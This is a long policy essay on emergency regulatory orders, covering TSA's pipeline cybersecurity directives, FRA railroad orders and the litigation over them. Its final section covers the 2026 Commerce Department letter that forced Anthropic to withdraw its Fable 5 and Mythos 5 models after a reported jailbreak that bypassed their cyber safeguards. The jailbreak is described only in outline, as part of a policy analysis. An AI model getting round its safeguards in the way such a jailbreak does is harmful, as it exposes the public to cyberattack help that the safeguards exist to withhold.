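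In an August 24 letter to TSA, seven trade associations for refiners, pipeline companies and gas utilities warned that "prescriptive" requirements and "untenable timelines" could disrupt pipelines or make them less safe (AFPM, AGA, AOPL, API, APGA, INGAA and GPA Midstream, 2021). TSA allowed operators to propose alternative measures, but the associations did not know how it would judge a proposal, how long a decision would take, or what would happen if the deadline passed while a company was waiting. Some operators also shared networks with other businesses in the same corporate group and were guessing which computers the directive covered.

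The associations also complained about secrecy. The TSA Administrator had told a Senate committee that additional threat information explained the urgency, but the government had not shared that information with the companies that might be attacked. It had offered a secret briefing only to a limited group of associations in Washington.

Although the trade associations complained about a lack of consultation, TSA had sent them drafts, held calls with industry reviewers and accepted written comments before issuing the directives, according to slides that PHMSA (2021) posted from an advisory committee meeting. The associations acknowledged that TSA had adopted some of their recommendations, but argued that a full rulemaking would have solved many of the remaining problems. They also suggested that TSA could find quicker ways to take comments on sensitive material.

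The letter does not identify any measure that would have endangered a pipeline, perhaps because the directive was secret. We therefore can't judge how serious the safety problem was. But TSA's later changes suggest that the associations were at least partly right. TSA amended the directive in December 2021 to give operators more flexibility, and replaced its basic approach seven months later.

### From prescribed measures to outcomes

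On July 21, 2022, TSA (2022) announced a new version of the second directive that focused on "performance-based – rather than prescriptive – measures". TSA now stated the results it wanted, and each operator proposed how to achieve them on its own systems. For example, operators had to separate their networks so that an intruder in one could not easily reach another.

Operators had until October 25 to submit a cybersecurity implementation plan describing their measures and a schedule. They had to keep following the old directive until TSA approved the plan, according to a summary by the security company Dragos (2022). Operators that disliked the old directive's measures therefore had an incentive to write a plan good enough for TSA to approve.

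Once TSA approved a plan, its inspectors used it to decide whether the operator was complying. Operators also had to keep a plan for responding to incidents and send TSA an annual plan for testing their defenses.

Unlike FRA, which only monitored the plans that railroads wrote in 2013, TSA approved each plan in advance, partly because it had only about 100 to read. When TSA tested its paperwork estimates with three pipeline companies, it learned that first submissions between 2021 and 2023 had often needed several revisions because operators were confused about what the agency wanted and how much detail to give. TSA dealt with this in individual meetings, and by January 2026 it had approved every covered operator's plan.

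The same test showed that each operator spent about 800 hours a year keeping up its plans, assessments and records, compared with a total of 600 in TSA's previous estimates. Most of the difference came from the annual assessments, which took 160 hours, four times what TSA had expected.

The rewrite was probably an improvement, since a company knows its own control systems better than TSA does. But the hard part for TSA is now judging 100 different plans rather than writing one good rule, and that requires skilled staff. Although TSA eventually published the directive, the approved plans are still sensitive security information, so the public can read what outcomes TSA wants but not what any company has promised to do to achieve them.

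### Five years of renewals

TSA wrote each directive to expire after about a year, then kept renewing both:

| Date | What TSA did |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Issued the first directive |
| July 2021 | Issued the second directive |
| December 2021 | Clarified which incidents operators must report; made the second directive more flexible |
| May 2022 | Renewed the first directive and doubled the time to report an incident |
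| July 2022 | Rewrote the second directive around outcomes |
| May and July 2023 | Renewed both, with new testing requirements in the second |
| May and July 2024 | Renewed both and clarified definitions and duties shared with contractors |
| May 2025 | Renewed both |

The oversight board ratified all ten versions issued through July 2024, according to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2025). It took 37 days to ratify the first, missing the legal limit of 30 days, but met the limit for the rest. In 2024 it authorized TSA to extend the two current directives past their expiration dates without another vote. TSA could change only the expiration date, and had to document why the extension was necessary and notify the board. The board no longer has to approve the same text every year, but this weakens the only review that the emergency power requires.

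The public also learns about these decisions late. The board ratified the 2024 directives in June and August, but the notice did not appear in the Federal Register until January 2025. Until then, an outsider could not tell from the Register whether the directives had remained in effect beyond their first 90 days.

TSA has been trying to write a permanent rule since at least 2022. The White House cleared an early notice asking for ideas in November 2022, Chemical Facility Security News reported. In July 2023, TSA expected to propose a rule that fall, according to *TSA updates security directive for pipeline operators with requirements for testing plans* (Mitchell, 2023). TSA published the proposal, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024), on November 7, 2024, about a year late. It covered railroads as well as pipelines, and the comment period closed in February 2025.

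The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) noted that the rule was still a proposal in June 2026. By then, more than five years had passed since the first directive, whereas FRA took 26 to 30 months to replace its orders on switches, phones and parked trains. TSA evidently expected the directives to continue in the meantime, because in January 2026 it was seeking clearance to keep collecting the plans and reports that the second directive requires.

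The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the directives and the proposed rule in November 2024. According to GAO, TSA said it had acted "with industry feedback and federal oversight approval". Approved plans and ratified directives show that TSA and the companies agree on what to do, but they are not evidence that pipelines have become harder to attack.

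### Whether an emergency can last for years

Railroads brought the most direct challenge to these renewals, because TSA had used the same power on them. It issued basic cybersecurity directives to higher-risk railroads in December 2021 and more detailed ones in October 2022. Two subsidiaries of the Canadian railroad CN sued over the 2024 and 2025 renewals of the detailed directive. They argued that an emergency is a definite, unforeseen event, like a fire or a flood, not a constant threat.

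The two main railroad associations supported the railroads' suit against TSA. ASLRRA and AAR (2024) argued that TSA should use its emergency power narrowly, to respond to a discrete event, and pointed out that other agencies had regulated cybersecurity through notice and comment. They said TSA had not shown emergency circumstances that would justify "continuous renewal" (quoted in Railway Age, *ASLRRA, AAR File Amicus Brief in Support of Railroads Suit Against TSA*).

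TSA answered that the danger was continuing and changing. It based each renewal on recent intelligence about Russia, China and criminal groups, and said each time that it intended to write a permanent rule. The notice ratifying the 2024 pipeline directives also mentioned attackers testing malware developed with AI.

The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with TSA in August 2025 in *Grand Trunk Corporation v. Transportation Security Administration* (FindLaw). The judges found that CN's definition had "intuitive appeal" but that the test under the statute is whether TSA must act immediately, a decision left largely to the Administrator. They noted that some national emergencies have lasted for decades, gave weight to the board's repeated approval, and deferred to TSA on national security. They even presumed that the board had ratified the May 2025 directive, although its 90 days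 had run out and no notice had appeared.

The court also held that TSA did not have to weigh the costs of its directives. Section 114 requires the agency to consider whether the costs of a "regulation" are excessive, but that requirement does not mention security directives. TSA had estimated that its proposed rule would cost freight railroads about $100 million a year, much of which they were already paying under the directives. An agency that chooses a directive over a regulation can therefore skip both public comment and the comparison of costs with benefits.

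The court's reading of the statute is probably right, but it sets no obvious end to the power. Russia and China will be able to attack American infrastructure for the foreseeable future, and each year will bring new intelligence about that threat. The threat explains why TSA did not want the directives to lapse, but TSA could take comments while they stayed in force, so it does not explain why TSA took two years to go from its early notice to a proposed rule. The judges thought the closing of the comment period suggested that a permanent rule was "near", but ten months later TSA had not issued one.

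TSA can issue an emergency directive without consulting even the industry, but an ordinary rule requires public comment. In an opinion by Srinivasan (2025), the D.C. Circuit considered a rule on screening airport workers that TSA had shown in draft only to airport operators. The court held that TSA should have let the general public comment, according to Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog.

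In the other case, TSA proposed cybersecurity requirements for large airports in August 2022, received hundreds of comments, and withdrew the proposal that November. In March 2023 it imposed much the same requirements as an emergency measure. The D.C. Circuit upheld them in *Spokane Airport Board v. Transportation Security Administration* (Rao, 2026). The airport also argued that the oversight board needed to ratify the measure, but the court could not consider this because nobody had raised it with TSA first. A company that wants to challenge an emergency measure in court should therefore include every objection in its first petition to the agency, even if it has only days to write one.

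Since 2016, Congress has required TSA to review and update its security directives every year, which may encourage TSA to renew them more than to replace them. If TSA had been under PHMSA's duty to begin a rulemaking after a year, little would have changed here, because it would have had to start on a permanent pipeline rule by mid-2022, only a few months before it did.

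## What changes when an order covers a whole industry

A regulator needs facts about a company to give it an emergency order. It can rely on more general facts when it binds a whole industry, but American agencies normally do that through notice-and-comment rulemaking. The courts have treated the factual basis for an order and the procedure for issuing it as separate problems.

| Order | Who had to obey | Days after the accident | Evidence | Review or amendment | How it ended, or the way out |
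|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 11 (1979), speed and inspections | One freight railroad | No single accident | 18 derailments | Amended several times | A court struck it down |
| No. 24 (2005), switches | Railroads with unprotected hand-operated switches | 34 | Accidents on eight railroads that year | Amended after informal comments | Permanent rule, 2008 |
| No. 26 (2008), phones | Railroads generally | 19 | Investigations and inspectors' observations | Draft discussed with industry and unions | Permanent rule, 2011 |
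| No. 28 (2013), parked trains | Railroads on the national network | 27 | Nearly 4,950 defects | One change by letter | Permanent rule, 2015 |
| No. 29 (2013), curves | Metro-North | 5 | Signals that did not enforce speed limits | FRA reviewed the railroad's plan | Reprogram the signals |
| Notices to states (2014) | Railroads with large Bakken oil trains | 7 | Repeated oil-train derailments | Guidance on confidentiality | Permanent rule, 2019 |
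| Tank trucks (2014) | National Distribution Services | 100 | 42 of 53 tanks lacked lawful tests or inspections | Upheld by PHMSA and a court | Prove that each tank was safe |
| No. 31 (2015), curves | Amtrak | 9 | Signals that did not enforce a speed limit | Amtrak could propose alternatives | Reprogram the signals or use an approved alternative |

Both companies that went to court were under single-firm orders. Companies under the industry-wide orders mostly asked for amendments and often got them within weeks.

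### When a hearing can come later

The Constitution forbids the government from taking liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a hearing first. But the hearing can come afterward if the danger is urgent. In October 1906, Chicago health officials demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold-storage warehouse because they believed it had gone bad. The company refused, arguing that frozen poultry could safely wait for a hearing.

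The U.S. Supreme Court's *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908) allowed the city to destroy unfit food without a hearing, even if the food could have been kept for a while. The officials' decision that the poultry was bad was not final. The owner could sue afterward, and the officials would then have to convince a jury that they had been right.

The city had also stopped all of the company's business until it handed over the poultry. The Court called this "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", although the company had set that complaint aside and the Court did not have to decide it. The remark suggests that an urgent danger justifies acting against the dangerous thing, but not closing the rest of the business to pressure its owner.

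The U.S. Supreme Court later approved the same sequence for a federal safety regulator. Congress let inspectors immediately stop surface coal mining that created an imminent danger to the public or threatened serious environmental harm. A coal producers' association and 63 of its members challenged the law, and a trial judge agreed that the inspectors' criteria were too subjective and the review too slow. The Court reversed that decision in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Assn., Inc.* (1981) because the law gave inspectors specific enough criteria and mine operators prompt review afterward.

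Both cases concerned action against a particular owner's property. Two older tax cases from Denver show why a measure that covers a large class may not require individual hearings. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city charged landowners for paving a street, and the charge for each lot depended on facts about that lot. The Supreme Court held that the owners had a right to argue in person and offer evidence.

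In the second case, Colorado had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent. *Bi-Metallic Co. v. Colorado* (Holmes, 1915) held that owners had no constitutional right to a hearing on the increase. Holmes reasoned that a government could not function if everyone affected by a general measure had to be heard individually, and that they are protected by their political power over the officials who adopt such measures. *Londoner* differed because it involved a small number of people, each affected on individual grounds.

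Emergency Order No. 24 resembles the Colorado tax increase. It applied to an estimated 685 railroads and was based on general facts about hand-operated switches. The Constitution therefore probably did not entitle each railroad to a hearing, though Congress gave them one by statute. FRA's 1998 order closing the Northwestern Pacific is more like *Londoner*, because it was based on that railroad's own crossings, track and broken promises.

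The number of companies an order affects in practice may matter more than its wording. FRA's 1972 order on cracked container cars applied to every railroad but affected the fleets of only two, so a court could reasonably have treated it as a decision about two companies.

### An order that looks like a regulation

An industry-wide order is easier to defend against a demand for individual hearings, so its opponents are more likely to argue that it is really a regulation. The Administrative Procedure Act's definition of a rule covers most general statements about what companies must do in the future, and section 553 of title 5 normally requires an agency to take comments before issuing a rule. Emergency Order No. 28, which governed how every railroad on the national network parked certain trains, fits that definition well.

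The act has its own exception for urgent cases, which lets an agency skip notice and comment if it finds "good cause" that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest" and states its reasons in the rule. Courts generally read the exception narrowly, and an agency that has known about a problem for years may struggle to explain why it can't wait a few months for comments. FRA would have faced this difficulty in 2013, when its main evidence was three and a half years of inspection records.

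FRA did not need the good-cause exception, because Congress had given it a separate power. A House committee explained in 1970 that FRA could issue emergency orders without first following the railroad law's rulemaking provisions. But FRA must find that an emergency situation exists, tell companies how to get relief, and offer a trial-type hearing afterward, none of which the good-cause exception requires.

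Review of an order can also take longer than the statute suggests. The procedures in Federal Railroad Administration (2010) gave FRA three months to decide a petition for review and kept the order in force in the meantime. To use the full three months, FRA would need the written finding that keeps an order in force past 30 days.

A hearing afterward is also a poor substitute for public comment, because it is designed for the companies that the order binds. Anyone can comment on a proposed rule. The environmental group Riverkeeper objected to letting railroads write their own parking plans without advance approval, and it did so by commenting on the permanent rule that FRA proposed in September 2014, 13 months after the order.

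Courts will protect the public's chance to comment unless Congress has clearly removed it. For example, the D.C. Circuit vacated TSA's requirement for screening airport workers, as the law firm Cozen O'Connor's *Behind Closed Doors No More* (2025) explained.

The railroads' lawsuit over TSA's cybersecurity directives raised the same issue about an emergency power. In a brief for a group of states, the South Carolina Attorney General (2024) argued that the directive was a legislative rule requiring notice and comment and called such directives "regulatory dark matter". The Seventh Circuit ruled for TSA because Congress had expressly let it skip those steps. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the court relied only on information in the directives, not on the classified material TSA had submitted.

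Congress was more careful with pipelines, providing in the 2016 law that an emergency order may not change PHMSA's duties under section 553 or amend the Code of Federal Regulations. *Comments of the Interstate Natural Gas Association of America* (2016) cites this clause as evidence that PHMSA could not use its orders for "broader policy objectives". PHMSA left the clause out of its regulations because the clause applies anyway.

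The clause gives no test for telling a proper emergency order from a regulation in disguise, since both can bind every operator. Duration is probably the most useful test. A six-month order to check a faulty valve does not affect PHMSA's ordinary duties, while a six-year order to do the same has in effect replaced a rule. PHMSA tries to address this with a one-year check on its orders.

### The railroad that defeated FRA

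The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) lost a major case over its emergency power in 1979. After a series of derailments, it had issued Emergency Order No. 11 (*Emergency Order Limiting Movement of Hazardous Materials*) to the Louisville & Nashville Railroad (L&N) on February 7. The order, which also applied to other railroads using L&N's track, limited every train carrying hazardous materials to 30 mph across a 10,600-mile network and doubled the required track inspections. An L&N executive said the order had cost several million dollars and driven away customers.

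The law at the time let FRA act only against a "facility or piece of equipment" in unsafe condition, so FRA treated the entire network as one facility. It cited 18 derailments, 11 of them caused by broken rails or defective track. Its inspectors had found 1,288 violations of track standards while inspecting 854 miles in the first half of 1978. But FRA did not specify in the order which stretches of track were defective.

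L&N also had trouble getting the order's restrictions lifted. Starting in March, it asked FRA to lift them on about 1,350 miles of track that it said now met federal standards. FRA was still considering those requests in June, when its lawyer told the court that FRA wanted to see better training, maintenance and discipline as well as good track.

In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Sullivan* (1979), Judge Gesell struck down the order, partly on constitutional grounds. He reasoned that when an order targets a specific hazard, a hearing held afterward is usually enough, because it can be short and can show whether the company has fixed the problem. A later hearing is not enough when the order addresses an "ill-defined and over-generalized emergency problem" and doesn't make clear how the company can get it lifted. L&N faced a long, unfocused hearing and would have had to obey the order until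 the hearing ended.

FRA appealed and asked to keep enforcing the order during the appeal. The D.C. Circuit refused, two to one, in *Louisville and Nashville Railroad Company v. John M. Sullivan* (1980). The majority wanted FRA to list the defective track, since FRA had inspection records and special cars for measuring rails. Judge Malcolm Wilkey, dissenting, objected to the "strange assumption" that emergency powers were "limited to little problems". He argued that if bad track was scattered over thousands of miles, FRA should be able to restrict the whole system and release each section once the railroad had shown that it was safe.

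The majority and Wilkey disagreed mainly about who should have to find out which track was safe. The majority was right that FRA should have listed the defects it knew about, because the railroad could then have repaired them faster. But a list based on those 1978 inspections would have covered at most 8 percent of the network. Wilkey's answer was better for track that nobody had inspected recently.

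Congress agreed with Wilkey. In October 1980, the *Federal Railroad Safety Authorization Act of 1980* replaced "facility or piece of equipment" with "unsafe condition or practice". The committee report quoted the dissent but added that an order should not be broader than necessary. The act also required FRA to explain how companies could obtain relief and introduced the 30-day limit on reviews. These changes answered much of Gesell's criticism.

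The new wording made most of FRA's later industry-wide orders possible. Before 1980, its broadest orders had dealt with equipment, such as uninsulated tank cars carrying flammable gas and freight cars with a certain kind of steel wheel. The old law would have been a weak basis for Emergency Order No. 26, because an engineer's phone can be dangerous even when it works perfectly. But Congress could not repeal the constitutional part of Gesell's ruling, so an order could still fail in court if it was vague about both the danger and how a railroad could get the order lifted.

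### Later cases

Three years later, a union tried to use the new wording to force FRA to issue an emergency order about a hotel in Magnolia, Alabama, where train crews slept. One bathroom served 22 rooms, and the union complained of vermin and a precariously placed propane tank. A trial judge ruled that the power covered only railroad operations. The Eleventh Circuit disagreed in *United Transportation Union v. Lewis* (Smith, 1983), because "conditions or practices" could include crew lodging. The court did not decide whether this hotel was dangerous enough for an order.

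A challenge to the hazardous-materials power failed in June 2016. Two workers had been welding one of National Distribution Services' tanks when it exploded, killing one of them. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucks, then found that at least 11 of the company's tanks had unauthorized welding repairs, and that most of the tanks it reviewed had not been lawfully tested or inspected. The agency barred the company from carrying hazardous materials in any of its tanks until the company showed that they were safe.

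The D.C. Circuit upheld the order in *National Distribution Services, Inc. v. United States Department of Transportation*. The company argued that the order was too broad, but the judges saw no reason to require the "least restrictive means" of ending an imminent hazard. This gives regulators some room for error when they write an order quickly. The judges also told the agencies to explain better how their evidence showed an imminent hazard, and criticized them for relying on a legal presumption from an earlier case without explaining where it came from.

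No court seems to have decided whether an industry-wide emergency order from FRA, or one under the hazardous-materials law, was valid. The L&N and National Distribution cases suggest that such an order would be most likely to survive a court challenge if it identified a specific practice, cited evidence that the practice was common, and set out how companies could get relief. Emergency Order No. 24 did all three. Emergency Order No. 28 was more vulnerable because it left the standard for railroads' parking plans vague.

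### Evidence about companies that have had no accident

The evidence against National Distribution concerned its own tanks, but under an industry-wide order, most companies can truthfully say that nothing has gone wrong on their property. Of the estimated 685 railroads that Emergency Order No. 24 would affect, for example, only eight had accidents involving misaligned switches in 2005 before the order.

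The order can still be justified, because accidents are rare even where a practice is dangerous. The regulator needs evidence that the companies share the practice, and separate evidence that the practice can cause serious harm. Other railroads' cars of the same design as the cracked 1972 container cars were likely to have the same weakness. For a practice like setting hand brakes, one railroad's failure is weaker evidence about the others, because one railroad may train and supervise its crews far better than another.

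Random inspections would help FRA estimate how common a problem is, which it could not do from its count of defects. If it had checked 200 parked trains chosen at random from many railroads and found 20 badly secured, it could have concluded that roughly one in ten had the problem.

Companies that have had no accident may also find it hard to dispute an order issued after another company's accident. The INGAA pointed out that they have little or no access to information about the cause, and that the operator involved usually agrees not to discuss the accident publicly while the NTSB investigates. A competitor might therefore have to petition for review before it can learn whether its own equipment has the same fault. Regulators could reduce this problem by giving every company bound by an order the technical findings behind it, including uncertain ones.

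### Costs for careful and small companies

An industry-wide order can burden careful companies because of other companies' mistakes. FRA partly avoided this in 2005 by automatically exempting railroads that had already protected their switches. It did less well with its 2013 order on parked trains, which required even a railroad with an excellent record to write a plan and brief its crews.

Some of these burdens do not depend much on a company's size. FRA estimated 40 hours for each railroad's plan, which is four hours per employee on a short line with ten employees and less than four seconds per employee on a railroad with 40,000. Some small railroads would have had fewer parking places to study, but someone has to read and understand the order even to write a short plan.

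The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires agencies to analyze how a regulation would affect small businesses, but only when they must publish a proposed rule. A regulator issuing an emergency order can still give small companies more time or a simpler procedure. It should be careful about exempting them altogether, because a small company can cause a huge accident, as MMA did at Lac-Mégantic.

A single-firm order avoids most of these costs, but it works only if the firm can comply. In May 2013, PHMSA published an emergency order telling the Lite Cylinder Company to recall gas cylinders (*Hazardous Materials*, 2013). The company had already gone out of business and its plant was closed, so customers could not return them. PHMSA instead told people to quarantine the cylinders, according to the Compressed Gas Association. An order addressed from the start to everyone who had a cylinder would have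 worked better.

### Competition and shared mistakes

Safety measures cost money, so a company that skips them can charge less. Suppose two railroads compete to carry oil, and slowing trains would cost each of them $2 million a year. If only one slows down, it may lose customers to the other. Ordering both to slow down removes the advantage of skipping the measure, and neither has to trust the other to keep a voluntary promise. Slower trains could still lose business to pipelines, which the order would not cover.

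An order that covers a single firm can drive away its customers, as L&N's did. Some of that loss may be fair if the company's negligence made the order necessary. The loss is harder to justify when the regulator picks a company because it happened to have the first accident.

An industry-wide order can also help large companies against smaller rivals. FRA's 2015 speed limit, for example, required less change from the biggest railroads, which had already agreed to slow some oil trains. This doesn't show that they supported the limit to hurt competitors, and the smaller railroads' trains were just as flammable. But a regulator should check whether a cheaper method would be as safe before making the largest companies' existing practice the standard.

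The worst disadvantage of an industry-wide order is that one mistake can affect every company at once. If ten companies independently choose their own safety methods, and each method has a one in ten chance of a serious flaw, an average of one company will have a flawed method. The chance that all ten will is one in ten billion. If a regulator makes all ten use a single method with the same chance of a flaw, the average is still one, but the chance that all ten will have a flawed method rises to one in ten.

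Real companies copy each other and hire the same consultants, so their mistakes are not fully independent. A regulator may also choose a better method than most companies would. Still, when nobody knows which method is best, the comparison is a good argument for ordering a result or letting each company choose its own method. When every company already understands the right method, as with setting a switch back to its normal position, a uniform requirement is easier to teach and inspect.

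Regulators can also correct a shared mistake quickly, as they did with the orders on cab cars, crude-oil testing and parked trains, and special approval is another safeguard. But these corrections depend on companies noticing the problem before it hurts someone. Companies will notice an expensive requirement immediately but may overlook an ineffective one if it costs them little.

### Whether the orders prevented accidents

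Nobody seems to have produced a good estimate of how many accidents these orders prevented. The best place to look would be accidents involving parked trains, because errors in securing them were causing roughly 60 a year. If Emergency Order No. 28 had reduced that to 45 a year, comparing the four years before the order with the four years after would probably have shown the drop, but FRA's published figures do not separate the two periods.

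Securement defects are a weaker measure because FRA's counts aren't adjusted for how many trains inspectors checked. Inspectors may also look harder after a disaster, so recorded defects could rise even while crews were parking trains more safely.

Releases of hazardous materials are too rare to show quickly whether the orders worked. FRA counted 20 accidents with a release in 2011. If the orders prevented a quarter of such accidents, we would expect about 15 in a later year, but a difference of five between two years could easily be chance. Most of those accidents would also have been unrelated to parked trains or crude oil.

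Rail shipments of crude oil grew rapidly until 2014, then fell by more than half by 2016 as oil prices dropped and new pipelines opened. If the risk per carload had stayed the same, derailments of oil trains would have fallen by roughly half without any emergency order. Counting accidents per carload would correct for some of the change in traffic, but the remaining shipments may have used different routes and trains of a different length.

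Other safety measures also overlapped with the orders. The largest railroads had promised lower speeds and more track inspections in 2014, and PHMSA's 2015 rule began the replacement of weaker tank cars. Emergency Order No. 30 lasted less than three months before that rule took over its speed limit. It would therefore be hard to tell whether any drop in punctured tank cars in 2017 came from the order, the railroads' promises or the stronger cars.

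Serious accidents continued. In June 2016, an oil train derailed and caught fire at Mosier, Oregon, after bolts holding the rails in place broke. The train was traveling at about 26 mph, below the 40 mph urban limit. None of the crude-oil orders had dealt with track maintenance, so the accident shows a limit to what they covered rather than a failure to enforce them.

In 2017, the National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, published *Safely Transporting Hazardous Liquids and Gases in a Changing U.S. Energy Landscape*, a study of how oil, gas and ethanol are transported. The study recommended more frequent and thorough inspections of rail routes that regularly carry these liquids, and urged PHMSA to review what had worked and failed in the response to the energy boom since 2005. It came too early to measure the full effect of the 2015 tank-car rule, because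 the main deadlines for removing the oldest cars from crude-oil service fell in 2018.

Some of FRA's rules on parked trains applied only to trains with 20 or more cars of flammable liquid, so FRA could have learned more about the effect of its orders by having inspectors compare trains just above and just below that number. If crews secured trains with 21 such cars much better than trains with 19 after August 2013, but not before, the order would be the most likely explanation. A similar improvement in both groups would be harder to interpret, because the Lac-Mégantic disaster had frightened the whole industry and some of the order's duties applied to every train.

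The two orders on curves provide the closest thing to a comparison group. FRA ordered Metro-North to protect its curves but only advised Amtrak to do so, and Amtrak then had the fatal derailment in Philadelphia. This is some evidence that orders work better than advice, but a single accident cannot show how effective the order was.

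## The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that it needed a license to let any foreign person use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Much like FRA's action against Metro-North in 2013, the requirement bound one named company immediately and without a hearing. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The department used export-control law because no statute gives it an emergency power over AI models like FRA's power over railroads.

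### Eighteen days

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has safeguards against misuses such as cyberattacks, and Mythos 5 lacks some of them, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public that same week but tightly limited access to Mythos 5, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

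Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The license requirement covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Anthropic's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

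Some businesses had built Fable 5 into coding tools, sales platforms and other software that sent requests to it automatically. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find and reroute every such connection, and to check whether foreign employees or contractors could still reach the models through another supplier. Like FRA's order to Amtrak, the letter named one company but created work for others that depended on it.

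Anthropic complied, publicly disputed the decision and negotiated. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic's foreign staff, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees use Mythos 5. The letter did not mention exemptions for Fable 5, the model the public had lost access to, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

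### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick did not give Anthropic specific details of the national security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary about a day before the letter, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

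*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the government's side as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model and used export controls only after the company refused. A senior official likewise blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the problem, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

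Anthropic described a much smaller problem, saying the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration the company reviewed, the technique had turned up a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic wrote that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. It added that the US government and others had tested the model for thousands of hours before release without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of its cyber abilities.

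The flaws were minor, but that is weak evidence, because a method that finds small flaws in one program might find serious ones in another. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, so the government also had good reason to worry about any way around them. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 is a better argument, because if it is right, anyone who wanted this help could still get it after June 12. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and in late July Rasser still found it unclear whether any third party had validated the jailbreak claims.

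The two sides also gave different impressions of how much warning Anthropic had. Sacks said the company had turned down a request. Anthropic's statement that day mentioned no such request and complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Both accounts could be true if officials asked by phone and Anthropic wanted to see proof first. Even on Sacks's account, the government cut off the product about a day after hearing about the problem. By contrast, FRA spent years on agreements, inspections and a compliance order before it closed the Northwestern Pacific.

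### An export license as an emergency power

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can send a company a private letter saying that a certain transaction now needs a license. The requirement takes effect at once and applies only to the company that receives this "is informed" letter. The bureau had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but according to Greenberg Traurig, the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model came on June 12.

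Section 4821 of title 50 exempts the department's work under the statute from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act: notice-and-comment rulemaking, formal hearings, and the ordinary standards for judicial review. A company can still sue, but it mostly has to argue that the department exceeded the authority Congress gave it or violated the Constitution. It can't simply argue, as it could against most agencies, that the decision was arbitrary or based on little evidence.

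The exemption does not remove procedures in the export statute itself. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed one of them, the interagency and public notice process that the act requires for identifying emerging technologies (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that Commerce's letter did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

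Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on June 16, allowing lawyers to see the two provisions he had cited. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the choice odd. One provision concerns military-intelligence uses by customers from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

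A harder legal question is whether a person who types a question into Fable 5 has received an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The rule fits the case of a foreign Anthropic engineer who handles the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. But an ordinary user receives only an answer, while the weights stay on a server. The Harvard Law Review essay pointed out that the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and that "potential access" to technology does not count as releasing it.

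Commerce could make two arguments. The first is that access might amount to a slow release of the technology, because foreign laboratories can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the replies, a method called distillation. The second is that some of the replies might themselves be controlled information, for instance if they help someone build software for cyberattacks. The second argument is better, but it would support a ban on particular replies more easily than a ban on the whole model. Rozenshtein, who thought the legal framework at least plausible, also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover it.

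Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, filed the first lawsuit on June 23, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. A week later the department lifted the controls.

Export controls were also a poor fit for the danger. If the jailbreak was dangerous, an American criminal could have used it as easily as a foreign one, but export controls don't restrict a citizen at home. They did restrict Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to repair the flaw, and who had to wait two weeks for the second letter. The public was completely protected from Fable 5, for better or worse, only because Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship.

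### How the letter compares with a railroad order

| | Railroad emergency order (49 U.S.C. 20104) | Commerce's letter to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Must describe the condition or practice that causes the emergency | Gave no specific details of the concern |
| Publication | FRA publishes its orders in the Federal Register | Private, until Bloomberg published it |
| Route to relief | Must set out standards and procedures for relief | A license or a new decision by Commerce, with no public criteria |
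| Hearing afterward | Formal hearing if the company petitions | No right to a formal hearing |
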